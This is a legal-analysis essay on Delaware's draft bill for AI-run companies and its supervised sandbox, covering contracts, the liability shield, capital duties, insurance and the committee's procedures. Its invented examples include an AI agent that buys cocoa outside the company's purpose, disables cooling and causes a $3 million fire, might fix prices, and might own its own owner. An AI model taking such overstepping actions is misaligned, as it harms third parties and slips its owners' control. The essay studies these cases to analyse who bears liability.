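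Subsection (f) does not exclude criminal trials from the presumption of intent, but the presumption may also fail there. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Jurors could have understood this as relieving prosecutors of their duty to prove intent. An AIC on trial for a crime that requires intent could raise the same objection.

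### A contract outside the statement of purpose

Suppose Harbor Coffee's agent finds cocoa at a low price and signs a contract to buy $180,000 worth from an importer, for delivery in three months. The company's stated purpose covers only roasted coffee. The price of cocoa then falls by a third, and Harbor Holdings wants to cancel. Does the contract bind Harbor Coffee?

The lack of a human signature would not prevent a contract, because Delaware Code's *Automated transaction* (2024) already lets electronic agents form one even if no individual reviewed its terms. Delaware Code's *Attribution and effect of electronic record and electronic signature* (2014) lets the importer prove in any manner that the signature was the company's act, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked. The dispute would instead be about whether the company had the power to buy cocoa and whether the agent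 had the authority to commit the company to the purchase.

Harbor Coffee could argue that it lacked the power to make the contract, because § 81-204 allows it to act only within its statement of purpose. Courts once held that a contract beyond a corporation's powers was void under the doctrine of ultra vires. Delaware's corporation statute largely abolished that defence, so a corporation cannot ordinarily avoid a contract by citing its own charter. Chapter 81 contains no equivalent rule for AICs.

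The importer can reasonably respond that § 81-204 does not declare such contracts void, though § 81-502(d) uses that word for improper transfers of ownership. The draft also makes a member liable in some cases when the AIC conducts business outside its purpose, which suggests that such business can have legal effect. Cocoa might also be "convenient" for a company that supplies hotels with hot drinks, but this argument is weak because the statement mentions only coffee.

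Authority is harder for the importer to establish. An agent has actual authority to do what the company has expressly or implicitly permitted. A general instruction to find good bargains can imply permission for many purchases that nobody listed. *AI Agents and the Law* compares this with the problem of getting an AI system to act well on incomplete goals. But implied permission would not normally override an express limit, and the operating agreement cannot change the statement of purpose. The agent therefore had no actual authority to buy cocoa.

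The importer would rely on apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the company did, that the agent may act for it. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, a newsletter article by a lawyer who drafts operating agreements, predicts that this doctrine would probably bind an AIC to a counterparty with "no way to know" that the agent had exceeded an internal limit. That is persuasive for a spending cap in a private operating agreement, but not for the cocoa contract. The company's certificate contains its statement of purpose, and § 81-103(d) deems all outsiders to know the contents of the company's filings, whether or not they have read them.

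The importer might not have had any other warning, because the disclosures that § 8008 requires an AIC to make before dealing with a counterparty do not include its statement of purpose. In three decades of practice, The Innovation Attorney has never seen a dispute over authority depend on the certificate of formation, but disputes involving an AIC often could.

The agent's signed record would not settle the matter either. The Innovation Attorney contends that a contract would bind an AIC only if its compliance system could prove the agent had acted within its authority. The draft bill contains no such condition. A good record would help a judge reconstruct what happened, but the judge would still have to decide how the law applies.

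Harbor Coffee has the better argument on the text alone while the cocoa remains undelivered. Its position weakens once it takes the goods. If it sold the cocoa to hotels, a court could require it to pay for what it received, and might find that it had adopted the contract by keeping the benefit. Harbor Holdings could also amend the statement of purpose and then accept the deal. It could not backdate the amendment, because § 81-116 allows retroactive correction only of a filing that was inaccurate or defectively signed when made.

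If the contract does not bind the company, the importer may have nobody to sue. A human agent who signs without authority is usually liable to the other side, but software has no assets to pay damages. Harbor Holdings could be liable only if it knew or should have known that the purchase fell outside the company's purpose. Its company could keep the bargains that turned out well and try to cancel the others. The legislature could prevent this by applying the corporate rule to AICs, so that a breach of the statement of purpose would have consequences for the owner without cancelling the outsider's contract.

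### Whether an AIC could own another through an ordinary company

Section 81-201(a) bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, but the draft does not bar it from owning an ordinary Delaware LLC if doing so serves its statement of purpose, and a Delaware LLC may be a member. Harbor Coffee could therefore apparently form an LLC, which could apply to the committee and form a second AIC. The agent running Harbor Coffee would control the LLC and, through it, could choose the second company's manager, alter that manager's software and decide when the second company sued.

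The wording of the ownership ban suggests that it does not cover indirect ownership. The drafters used the words "directly or indirectly" in § 81-303(a), which protects a member from liability, but not in the ban. A court might still read the ban as covering indirect ownership, since otherwise an extra filing would be enough to avoid it.

Harbor Holdings' own parent could even transfer Harbor Holdings to Harbor Coffee. The AIC would then own the LLC that owned it, with no human or outside company as the ultimate owner. Chapter 81's rules on transfers would not clearly apply, because Harbor Holdings would still hold the interest in the AIC. Other Delaware law might not allow this circular ownership, and owning Harbor Holdings might not fit a statement of purpose about coffee. The committee could refuse an applicant with this structure, but the transfer might come after approval. To guard against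 that, the committee could make approval conditional on no change in who owns the member, and the legislature could extend the ban to any entity that an AIC owns or controls.

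## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm

Someone harmed by an AIC could try to collect from the company, its owner, an insurer or the developer of the agent. The draft bill protects the owner from most of the company's debts, but it also requires the owner to keep enough money in the company to cover them. It doesn't explain how to reconcile these two rules. The interpretation could make a difference of millions of dollars to the victim of a large accident.

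### The liability shield and its exceptions

Section 81-303(a) of the Delaware General Assembly draft makes an AIC's debts "solely" the company's own. The member is not personally liable for them just because it is the member or acts as one, even after the company dissolves. Under subsection (b), neglecting formalities in running the company is not enough on its own to make the member liable.

Subsection (c) limits two other arguments for holding the owner liable. One is that the company was a mere "instrumentality" of its owner, a common ground for piercing the corporate veil. The other is that the company acted as the owner's agent, so the owner is liable for its acts as an employer is for an employee's. Neither argument can succeed by itself if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the harmful act, even if that act then leaves the company insolvent.

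If the AIC was short of capital, subsection (c) would stop blocking the instrumentality and agency arguments, but the victim would still have to win one of them under general Delaware law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez overstate the clause's effect when they describe a failure to capitalize the company as an exception to the shield. The draft also requires the company to log its agent's activity and tell counterparties that it is a supervised test entity. The Innovation Attorney treats both requirements as conditions of the shield, but § 81-303 does not make the shield depend on either.

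Subsection (d) contains the true exceptions, which make the member liable even if the company is well funded. They apply if the member used the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". They also apply if the member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

Section 81-102(29) extends "willful" beyond its usual sense of intentional lawbreaking to cover a person who "should have known" that the law prohibited conduct of that kind, so a member could lose its protection over a violation it never noticed. But the member must also have "used" the AIC for the violation. If Harbor Coffee's agent fixed prices with a rival's agent on its own initiative, Harbor Holdings could argue that it had used the company only to sell coffee. That argument would be plausible in the first week of the price-fixing but much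 less so after a year of suspicious invoices.

Subsection (d) of the draft doesn't specify whether, when an exception applies, the member must pay all the company's debts or only those the misconduct caused. If Harbor Holdings knowingly let the agent trade in cocoa, it should presumably pay the cocoa importer, but it's less obvious that Harbor should also pay a cyclist whom the coffee van hit that week. The narrower reading is more sensible, because otherwise a single stray purchase would end the member's protection against all the company's creditors.

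A clause in the sandbox chapter could help people who had no dealings with the company. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose that it and its owner are protected "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation" (§ 8008(a)(3)). The cyclist had no transaction with anyone, and the sandbox chapter overrides the company chapter, so she could argue that the shield does not apply to her. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because the clause only sets out what a notice must contain, while § 81-303 covers any "debt, obligation, or other liability".

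### Claims that the shield leaves alone

The draft keeps the ordinary rule that owners remain liable for their own wrongs (§ 81-302(c)). If Harbor Holdings chose an agent that it knew tended to override safety alarms, a victim could sue Harbor Holdings for negligence. The claim would be based on the owner's own careless choice, so it would not depend on the company's capital.

The sandbox rules could make such claims easier to bring. Every applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent, so an owner that saw the agent misbehaving and left it running could hardly claim that it had no way to stop it. The member must also document its own actions in signed records (§ 81-404), which a victim's lawyers could demand in a lawsuit. But an owner that pays no attention to the agent will have fewer actions to explain. Courts would have to decide how much supervision a careful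 owner owes when the company is meant to operate without routine supervision.

Section 8003(d) leaves participants in the sandbox subject to all of Delaware's criminal and consumer protection laws. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez rely on this as one of the plan's "real protections", but it may not do much for victims. A criminal fine would come out of the same limited pool of money as compensation, and consumer law would matter less because participants could deal only with entities.

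A victim might also sue the agent's developer, which may be the richest business involved. No clause in the draft protects developers. But since *Cline v. Prowler Industries* (1980), Delaware's courts have refused to apply strict product liability, which requires no proof of fault, to the sale of goods. The victim would ordinarily have to show that the developer was negligent or broke a warranty, using evidence about training and testing that the developer holds.

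The developer could also blame the owner, which chose the agent, may have altered it, and decided what equipment it could control. Arbel and colleagues point out that what appears to be one agent is often a group of instances built on several models. There might then be several developers to sue, each of which could blame the others.

### How much money an AIC must hold

An AIC is "adequately capitalized" only if it meets all five parts of a test in § 81-102(1). It must be able to stay in business as a going concern. It must have enough capital for the businesses it engages in, and it must be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its total liabilities plus the minimum capital amount. It must also hold at least the minimum capital amount in cash or in safe securities that mature within three months of purchase. Money in a pledged or restricted bank account does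 not count as cash.

The last two parts can be checked with arithmetic, but the others require judgement. The draft leaves open whether enough capital "for the businesses" means enough to trade or enough to pay for the accidents that such a business tends to cause. Under the second reading, a company that transports chemicals would need far more capital than one that designs logos.

The proposal lets the Secretary of State determine the minimum capital amount. It contains no formula, range, or instruction to consider how dangerous a business is. She could apparently set one figure for every AIC or a different figure for each.

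The member must put in the starting capital and, under § 81-402(b), contribute more "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". The member owes this money to the company, but § 81-403(c) lets any creditor enforce the duty on the company's behalf.

Delaware's LLC statute already gives creditors a weaker version of this right. Law.co's *Tamer Hassanein v. NTO Fund I* describes a lawsuit in which a lender invoked it, suing an LLC that had not repaid him and a co-founder who had never paid in the capital meant for the repayment. The LLC statute helps only creditors who relied on the owner's promise when they extended credit, which an accident victim never does. Section 81-403(c) has no such condition, so a victim with a judgment against an AIC could apparently use it.

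Suppose the Secretary has set the minimum capital amount at $250,000, and Harbor Coffee has debts of $400,000 and assets of $700,000, including $300,000 in cash. The company passes the asset test because its assets exceed the required $650,000, and it passes the cash test with $50,000 to spare.

Harbor Holdings can take some of this money out, but § 81-407 forbids any distribution that would leave the company short of capital. On these figures it could take just under $50,000. If it took $100,000 knowing that this was too much, it would have to return a little over half (§ 81-408). If the agent had miscalculated and Harbor Holdings did not know, § 81-408 would not apply, but the top-up duty would still seem to require Harbor Holdings to put about the same sum back.

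### A $3 million fire

In the invented example, suppose Harbor Coffee's agent switches off the cooling for some equipment in the company's rented warehouse to save electricity. A fire starts and destroys the printing works next door, at a cost of $3 million. Harbor Coffee's own assets survive. The printing business has never dealt with Harbor Coffee, and neither business has insurance. A court holds Harbor Coffee liable for the whole loss.

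| Part of the capital test | Before the fire | After the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Can continue as a going concern | Probably passes | Almost certainly fails |
| Has enough capital for its business | Open to argument | Almost certainly fails |
| Can pay debts as they fall due | Passes | Fails once the printer's judgment is due |
| Assets exceed liabilities plus the minimum capital amount | Passes: $700,000 against $650,000 | Fails: $700,000 against $3,650,000 |
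| Holds the minimum capital amount in cash | Passes: $300,000 against $250,000 | Passes until the company starts paying |

If the shield prevails, creditors with claims of $3.4 million have only the company's $700,000 to share, so each receives about 21 cents on the dollar. The printer gets about $618,000 and loses nearly $2.4 million. If the earlier $400,000 were a bank loan secured on everything the company owned, the bank would take its money first and leave the printer only $300,000.

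The result reverses if the top-up duty covers the new debt. Harbor Coffee has $700,000 in assets and would need more than $3.65 million to be adequately capitalized again, so Harbor Holdings would owe it just over $2.95 million. The printer could enforce that duty and recover its whole loss, and the other creditors would also receive full payment.

The printer can make a good case from the wording that the owner must top up the company's capital. Section 81-402(b) uses the word "must", sets no upper limit and makes no exception for accidents. The capital test applies "as of any date of determination", which includes the day after a fire, and it counts all liabilities, even contingent ones. The printer could also argue that this duty is consistent with the owner's liability shield, because Section 81-303 stops creditors from treating the company's debts as the owner's, while the top-up is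 a debt the owner owes to the company.

Harbor Holdings has good arguments too. Section 81-303(a) protects a member from liability for the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". A top-up made only to pay the printer looks very much like indirect liability by way of contribution. The protection in subsection (c) depends on the company's capital at the time of the act, and that date would hardly matter if the owner had to restore the capital after every disaster. Section 81-604(d) also limits what creditors of a dissolved AIC can recover from the member to the assets the member received after dissolution. On this view, the top-up duty covers ordinary trading losses and the gradual loss of capital, but not a sudden debt to an accident victim.

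That distinction is hard to find in § 81-402, which does not separate one kind of liability from another. But a court would hesitate to read the duty so broadly that it left little of the liability shield, which the bill's principal drafter calls the reason to take part. Neither side could be confident of winning, so the printer might settle for between $618,000 and $3 million after both sides had spent heavily on lawyers.

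The draft also counts contingent liabilities without explaining how to value them, which matters just after the fire, when the printer has only a disputed claim. If Harbor Coffee's accountants gave the printer an even chance of winning and counted half of its claim, the owner would already owe a top-up of about $1.45 million. If they thought the claim was hopeless, the owner might owe nothing until the judgment.

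Harbor Holdings could meanwhile dissolve the company, which a member may do at any time. A dissolved AIC may keep trading for a reasonable time to get the best value for its assets (§ 81-602(d)), but it otherwise exists only to be wound up. Harbor Holdings could therefore argue that its duty to keep the company adequately capitalized had ended. The printer would reply that the duty arose on the night of the fire. Section 81-403(b) continues the duty if the member dissolves, but doesn't address the dissolution of the AIC itself.

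The duty to indemnify the member adds to the confusion. Under § 81-704(a), an AIC must reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because of its position as member. The clause makes exceptions for breaches of the member's duties of loyalty and care and of the limits on distributions, but not for a breach of the top-up duty. Under a literal reading, Harbor Holdings could lose a lawsuit, pay $2.95 million into the company and then ask for the money back, though a court is unlikely to allow that.

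Legal fees are a more realistic worry. An AIC may advance the member's fees during a case as long as the member promises to repay them if it turns out not to deserve reimbursement. If Harbor Coffee advanced $200,000 and never got it back, it would have $500,000 left for its creditors. With the shield in force, the printer's share would fall from about $618,000 to about $441,000.

### When the owner is also short of money

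Even the reading that favours the printer helps only if Harbor Holdings, the Pennsylvania wholesaler's LLC, can pay. During the test, an AIC's member must be an entity, so every AIC would have at least two layers of limited liability between its debts and any human being. If Harbor Holdings has only $50,000 apart from its stake in the AIC, the top-up would add that sum to the pool, and the printer would receive about $662,000 instead of $618,000. To recover money from the wholesaler, the printer would have to persuade a court to disregard the LLC's limited liability or show that the wholesaler did something wrong.

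Section 8005(c)(9) addresses part of this problem by requiring applicants to prove that they are adequately capitalized and that the AIC will be too. But all five parts of the definition describe "the AIC", so it is unclear how they apply to its owner. A holding company whose only business is to own one AIC might need very little capital for that business. It might even satisfy both requirements with the same $250,000, by showing the committee the money it was about to put into the AIC. The draft also does not expressly require the owner to stay well funded after approval.

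The Sandbox Committee may attach conditions to an approval, so it could fill this gap by requiring the wholesaler to guarantee Harbor Holdings' top-up duty, much as a bank asks the baker for a personal guarantee. Without such a condition, a careful applicant would have a strong incentive to choose an owner with no money.

### Is the shield too generous?

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its justification was underdeveloped, according to TechSpot. James Comer has raised a related objection in Congress. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asked why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", referring to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

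Baker's criticism is persuasive if the shield overrides the top-up duty. Harbor Holdings would then lose only its $300,000 stake in a company that did $3 million of damage, and the printer would bear most of the loss. If the duty overrides the shield, a solvent owner would pay for everything. That owner would face much more liability than the owner of an ordinary LLC, and the state might struggle to find anyone willing to take part. Jenkins reports that the legal scholar Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection, and the top-up duty is a good reason to share her doubt.

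Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who back the proposal, had defended it in July, before Baker's comments appeared. They argued that an AIC would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They pointed out that the shield would apply only inside the sandbox and only to participants that followed the rules. They also promised "capital tied to liability".

A defined target helps a victim who would otherwise spend years working out whom to sue, but the target may have no money. The promise of capital tied to liability is stronger, though it holds only if the top-up duty covers accidents, because a minimum that an official sets in advance may not match the harm a company later does. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the drafter, likened the liability shield to that of any LLC, which fits the reading that the duty does not cover accidents. The proposal's two main public explanations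 therefore imply different answers about who would pay the printer.

Another argument comes from Patrick Callahan, the subcommittee's chair, whom Spotlight Delaware quoted as saying that "Technology companies will operate regardless", which leaves the problem with the people they do business with. A business can already run an AI agent inside an LLC, and Delaware does not require LLCs to hold any minimum capital. An AIC would at least have $250,000 in the bank. But this also weakens the argument that the liability shield is an incentive to form an AIC, because a business that wants only limited liability can get it from an LLC with less paperwork and no committee.

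A better justification would be that a test produces knowledge that benefits everyone. If Harbor Coffee discovers that agents mismanage warehouses, other businesses and the legislature learn this for free. A state might reasonably reward a firm for taking that risk, but a liability shield makes the printer pay for the reward. A public compensation fund would spread the cost among the taxpayers who benefit from the lesson.

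### Firms too poor to pay

Economists call people or businesses "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay what a court might order. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Liability is supposed to make people careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. Someone who can pay for only a small part of that harm will spend too little on precautions, and may take up dangerous activities that would not be worthwhile if they had to pay for all of it.

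For the coffee company, for example, a $50,000 safety review of the agent might cut the chance of the $3 million fire from 4% to 1% (these numbers are again invented). The review would prevent an average loss of $90,000 (3% of $3 million), so it would be worth buying. But an owner with a full shield can lose only its $300,000 stake, so it would save an average of only $9,000 by spending $50,000, and would skip the review. If the top-up duty made it pay for the whole fire, it would have good reason to buy the review. An owner with only $50,000 to lose beyond its stake would still skip it, whichever reading the courts adopted.

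In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued that shareholders should pay the tort damages that their company cannot, each in proportion to their shareholding. A tort is a wrong, such as a negligent accident, for which the victim can sue. Accident victims, unlike lenders, cannot protect themselves by contract, so Hansmann and Kraakman saw much less reason to apply limited liability to victims' claims.

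Legislatures have not adopted the proposal, partly because of worries about pursuing thousands of shareholders and disrupting the trade in shares. Neither worry applies to an AIC, which has a single owner named on a public certificate. If the draft's top-up duty is read in the printer's favour, it would closely resemble the proposal but go further, because it would help ordinary lenders as well as accident victims.

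Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, replied in 1992 that investors would avoid unlimited liability by moving risky shares to holders whom American courts could not reach. An AIC's owner could avoid liability without going abroad, by holding the AIC through a thinly funded Delaware LLC. A duty to pay therefore requires some assurance that the owner can pay, or it will mostly affect owners who did not plan ahead.

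### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can provide that assurance. Most American states make drivers carry liability insurance because many of them could not pay for a serious crash. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 goes further by making the insurer of a self-driving car compensate victims first, then letting it recover the money from whoever was at fault. A similar rule for AICs would let the printer collect before the owner, the company and three developers settle who was at fault.

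Delaware's draft does not require insurance. Section 81-704(c) allows an AIC to buy insurance against liability connected with a person's position as a member, which chiefly protects the owner. The company's general powers would also let it insure against a warehouse fire, and the committee could make such a policy a condition of approval. The capital test does not mention insurance, so it is unclear how much a $3 million policy would reduce the top-up after a fire.

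Shavell returned to the subject in a 2005 article that compared compulsory insurance with minimum asset requirements, the approach Delaware has chosen. A minimum asset requirement gives owners more to lose, but it can exclude small firms whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance works better if insurers can see how careful firms are and set premiums accordingly. If they cannot, a fully insured firm has little reason to take care, and a minimum asset requirement may be better.

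For AICs, much would depend on whether insurers could judge an agent's behaviour. The signed records that the draft requires and results from the sandbox would help. Insurers are wary for now. PropertyCasualty360's *AI risks and D&O insurance* (2026) reports that insurers of company directors and officers have responded to AI with exclusions, higher premiums and demands for information about how businesses govern it. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC arguably "an entirely new challenge" for the same insurers. An AIC would have no human directors, and directors' insurance is a different product from cover for fires and road accidents, but sellers of general liability cover face the same shortage of past claims from which to set a price.

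Compulsory insurance would effectively ban AICs if nobody would sell them a policy at a reasonable price. Critics of the liability shield might welcome that, since a business that no insurer will cover may be too risky to run when strangers would bear the losses. The more serious objection to compulsory insurance is that insurers might refuse to cover harmless companies just because the technology is unfamiliar.

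The amount of insurance also matters. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, the compulsory insurance on each taxi was $10,000, far too little for a badly injured pedestrian. A legislature that required $250,000 of coverage from every AIC would leave the printer in much the same position.

Werbach proposes a system without a mandate, in which AI agents could register at three levels, with limited liability as an incentive. The highest level would require a surety bond. A surety is a third party that promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the business does not, and then tries to recover the money from the business. Werbach expects the register to supply the information an insurance market needs to develop on its own. A bond would suit the sandbox because a surety that might have to pay the printer would check the agent and Harbor Holdings' bank balance before the company opened its warehouse.

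## The supervised test programme

Under the draft bill, Harbor Holdings would need the state's permission before its agent could sell coffee, but it would not have to buy insurance or a surety bond. Chapter 80 sets out how the Sandbox Committee would admit, oversee and shut down an AIC.

### The Sandbox Committee

Section 8002 of the Delaware General Assembly draft gives the Committee ten voting members. The Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission are members because of the posts they hold. The Governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience of developing or implementing AI. The Secretary of State appoints the other two, and the draft sets no qualifications for them.

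The Governor and the Secretary therefore appoint six of the ten members, and each can remove their own appointees at any time. The Governor also appoints the Secretary, so the administration likely has seven votes. Any official action takes six, so the administration could admit a company even if the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the Commission's chair all objected. That makes those three a weaker check than their titles suggest. They may also send designees in their place.

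The Chief Justice's seat could create a conflict of interest, because appeals from the Court of Chancery go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The Chief Justice might have to withdraw from a case about an AIC that he or she had voted to admit. The seats for AI specialists could also create conflicts if they go to people whose employers sell AI agents. Chapter 80 has no rule on when a member must step aside, which leaves the matter to the state's general ethics law.

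Four legislators, one from each party's caucus in each house, would be non-voting members. They could read the files, but § 8002(h) would forbid them to share what they read with other legislators.

### The application

Under the draft, an applicant must be an entity formed in Delaware and must also qualify as a member under chapter 81, which rules out general partnerships. Spotlight Delaware described the rule slightly more broadly, reporting that any entity formed in Delaware could apply. Chapter 81 alone would allow an individual to own an AIC, but an individual who wanted to apply would first have to form a company or similar entity.

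On the form in § 8005(c), the company must disclose any convictions, civil judgments and official investigations involving Harbor Holdings or its key staff. The company must explain how its use of an AI agent would benefit the public, which rules would normally apply, and how it would protect other people's data. It must describe the risks to the hotels that buy its coffee and to people who never deal with the company. It must also prove that it has enough capital.

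The form does not have to include questions about which AI agent will run the business, who built it or how it has performed in earlier tests. The Committee may add such questions, and it could hardly judge the risks without the answers.

Every applicant also needs a plan for winding down the test, whether it ends on schedule, the owner leaves early, or the state stops it. If a hotel has paid for six months of coffee and the state stops the test after two, the plan might commit the Pennsylvania wholesaler to deliver the rest. The plan must also describe the emergency measures for stopping any unauthorised activity by the agent. Switching off the software may not be enough, since the agent's standing orders with suppliers would continue until somebody cancelled them.

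The Committee would set an application fee to cover the cost of running the programme (§ 8005(d)), so the fee could be high if few companies apply. If the programme cost a hypothetical $500,000, ten applicants might each owe about $50,000, while a hundred might each owe $5,000. The fee also applies to each innovation separately, so Harbor Holdings would pay again to test a restaurant.

### The review

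The Sandbox Administrator, who is the Secretary of State or someone she chooses, has 10 business days to check the application, consult the relevant agencies and make a recommendation. The Committee must decide within 30 calendar days of the filing, so it has about 16 days left if the recommendation arrives on the last permitted day. It may extend its deadline once by up to 30 days on its own, and it can agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60 days. The draft sets no consequence for missing a deadline.

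This is a short time to evaluate an AI agent, but § 8006(e) only requires the Committee to determine whether the application shows "an adequate understanding of the innovation" and a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and terminate it, and to protect counterparties if the test fails. Harbor Holdings could meet that standard without demonstrating its software.

The standard also leaves out bystanders. The application must describe the danger to a neighbouring printing works, but the Committee need only find that the plan protects counterparties, and the printer is not a counterparty. The Committee could still ask for a sprinkler system as a condition of approval. The legislature could make protecting the public an explicit requirement by adding "and the public" to § 8006(e).

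### Lifting state rules

An applicant must list every state law, regulation and licensing requirement from which it wants an exemption. Suppose a permit for food warehouses requires a named human manager, and Harbor Holdings asks the state to waive that requirement. The Administrator must ask the agency that issues the permit for its approval. If the agency does not approve, neither the Administrator nor the Committee can grant the waiver (§ 8006(d)(4)). Spotlight Delaware's summary said that companies could seek exemptions from any state rule but did not mention that agencies could veto them.

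The veto covers only rules that an agency administers or enforces. Private parties enforce some statutes by suing each other, with no agency involved, and the Committee could apparently waive those on its own. It could not waive criminal or consumer protection laws, or grant an exemption the applicant had not requested. Federal law would still apply in full.

Section 8003(c) of the draft exempts "the eligible sandbox applicant", which is Harbor Holdings, but the AIC, Harbor Coffee, would run the warehouse. Read literally, the section would give the waiver to a company that did not need it. A court would probably extend the waiver to the AIC, since the clause would otherwise have little effect, but adding one phrase would settle the question.

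Nobody seems to know which rules companies would want lifted. Allan Kyle, a member of the state's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that he could not foresee what applicants would request. Patrick Callahan agreed, saying, "We'll find out when people apply." Sandboxes usually begin with a known obstacle, such as a licence that a new type of firm cannot get. The only obstacle Delaware officials have clearly identified is company law, which chapter 81 would change without any waiver.

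### Tests without consumers

Counterparties must be entities, so Harbor Coffee could apparently sell to a hotel but not to its guests. This limit would rule out most shops, consumer apps and personal services, but the press summaries largely omit it.

The specific exclusion should prevail, although other clauses make the drafters' intention less certain. The definition of an innovation mentions benefits to "the public at large", and AICs must tell counterparties how to contact the Attorney General about "a consumer protection matter". Perhaps the drafters expected some sales to individuals and defined the term too tightly. But an innovation can benefit the public without being sold to it, and Delaware's consumer laws can protect some businesses too.

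The distinction between entities and individuals does not depend on how vulnerable a customer is. A self-employed photographer with a one-person LLC could buy from an AIC, but one without a company could not. Another AIC would also count as an entity, so two agents could trade with each other without a human managing either side.

It is less clear whether an agent may hire people. The innovation is the use of an agent "to conduct business", so a strict judge might decide that an agent that hires a driver is testing it on an individual. A more sensible reading would apply the limit only to customers and suppliers, since few businesses can run without workers. Harbor Coffee could avoid the problem by getting its drivers through a staffing company.

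Keeping consumers out makes the test safer but limits what the state could learn. Callahan argued for the programme partly because unaccountable agents are a problem for "ordinary Delawareans". A test among businesses would produce little evidence about how an AI manager treats a customer who is elderly, confused or easily persuaded. If the legislature later made the AIC permanent and opened it to consumers, it would be doing so without having tested the form on them.

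### Disclosures and the Court of Chancery

Before Harbor Coffee interacts with a hotel, § 8008 requires it to provide its owner's name and contact details, its registration number, and contacts for complaints. It must say that the test is temporary and give the exact date it expects the test to end. It must also disclose the liability shield and state that Delaware does not endorse the innovation. An agent that finds customers by email would have to include all this in its first message.

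The list does not include a plain statement that software runs the company. The hotel would have to infer this from the letters "AIC" in the name, or from the notice that the state has authorised the innovation. Harbor Coffee also does not have to reveal how much capital it holds or which rules the state has waived for it. The Committee can require further disclosures, and these three would help any business deciding whether to pay in advance.

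Under the last item on the list, a hotel that makes a deal after receiving the notice consents to the authority of Delaware's courts and agrees that only the Court of Chancery may resolve disputes about the deal. Chancery's judges know company law well and publish reasoned opinions, so their rulings in the first disputes over AI managers would guide everyone else.

For small claims, though, Chancery is expensive. If Harbor Coffee failed to deliver $4,000 worth of beans, the hotel could ordinarily sue in Delaware's Justice of the Peace Court, where a business can appear without a lawyer. In Chancery it would need a lawyer, whose fees could soon exceed the claim. The hotel would also lose the chance of a jury trial, which might lead to a challenge under the state constitution. The rule covers only disputes connected with a transaction, so the printer and the injured cyclist could still take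 their claims to a jury elsewhere.

### Stopping a test

Section 8009(e) gives the Administrator emergency power to immediately suspend or expel a participant and order its AIC dissolved if she has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the participant has broken the rules or is about to. The grounds include crimes, unfair practices, and business outside the statement of purpose or the approved application. They also include anything "contrary to public policy" or harmful to the interests of the state or its residents, which could cover almost any serious complaint.

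A power to suspend first and investigate later is easy to justify, because software can sign hundreds of contracts in an afternoon. Dissolution is harder to justify because it can destroy a solvent business over a suspicion, and the draft does not require a hearing beforehand. Harbor Holdings could appeal to the Committee, but the Secretary chairs it. If she had made the original decision herself, she would help judge the appeal against it unless she stepped aside.

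The Committee's decision would be final. Sections 8004 and 8009 exclude review under Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally governs how state agencies make regulations and how people challenge agency decisions in court. Under the draft, the decision is also not "otherwise appealable". Harbor Holdings might still argue that the state had taken its property without due process, because a state law cannot remove a federal constitutional claim. That would be a much harder case than an ordinary appeal.

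The same exclusion applies to admissions and to the programme's rules. A rival wholesaler could not use the Act to challenge a waiver that gave Harbor Coffee an advantage. The Committee could also write its rules without the public notice and comment that the Act requires for regulations, and the Administrator alone could issue emergency rules for 60 days. Admissions can reasonably be informal, because nobody has a right to join an experiment and a lawsuit could last as long as the programme. Those reasons do not justify informality in dissolving a company that the state has already admitted.

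### The calendar

The programme would open six months after enactment, or earlier if the Administrator published a notice. It would run for 30 months from that date, and each test could last up to 24 months from the day the AIC received its registration number. A full 24-month test would therefore outlast the programme if the AIC received its number more than six months after the programme opened. The whole act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The table assumes, for illustration, that the bill becomes law on July 1, 2027.

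| Event | Programme opens at once | Programme opens after six months |
|---|---|---|
| First applications | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Last start for a full 24-month test | January 1, 2028 | July 1, 2028 |
| Programme ends | January 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |
| Final report due, if a test runs to the end | July 1, 2030 | January 1, 2031 |
| Act expires | July 1, 2030 | July 1, 2030 |

On either timetable, only companies that start within the first six months can count on testing for the full 24 months allowed. Under the slower timetable, an AIC that started in January 2029 would have 18 months before the programme ended. Late entrants would face the same fee and paperwork for a shorter test, and the Committee may close applications early to keep them out.

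A more serious problem is the deadline for the final report, which the Committee must publish within six months of the end of the last test. This works if the programme opens at once, but if opening takes the full six months, the report could be due six months after the act expires. Legislators would then have to decide whether to extend the programme before they had its main findings. The Committee could publish earlier, and § 8013(a) permits interim reports but does not require them.

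The draft does not explain what would happen to a company that still exists after its test ends. A participant that gives 30 days' notice has up to 60 days after its test period to stop offering the innovation, while one that does not give notice must stop immediately. Both must keep meeting their ongoing obligations or find someone else to do so. The end of a test does not dissolve the AIC, which has "perpetual duration" under § 81-203(c) unless other state law limits it, so Harbor Coffee could still have a warehouse and a bank account but no permission to trade.

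When the act expired, the company would also lose the statute that created it. Chapter 81 has no procedure for turning an AIC into another kind of company. Delaware's LLC statute allows many other entities to convert into LLCs, so the owner may be able to convert the AIC before then. Courts would probably preserve existing debts and claims, but the draft should not leave creditors to rely on that.

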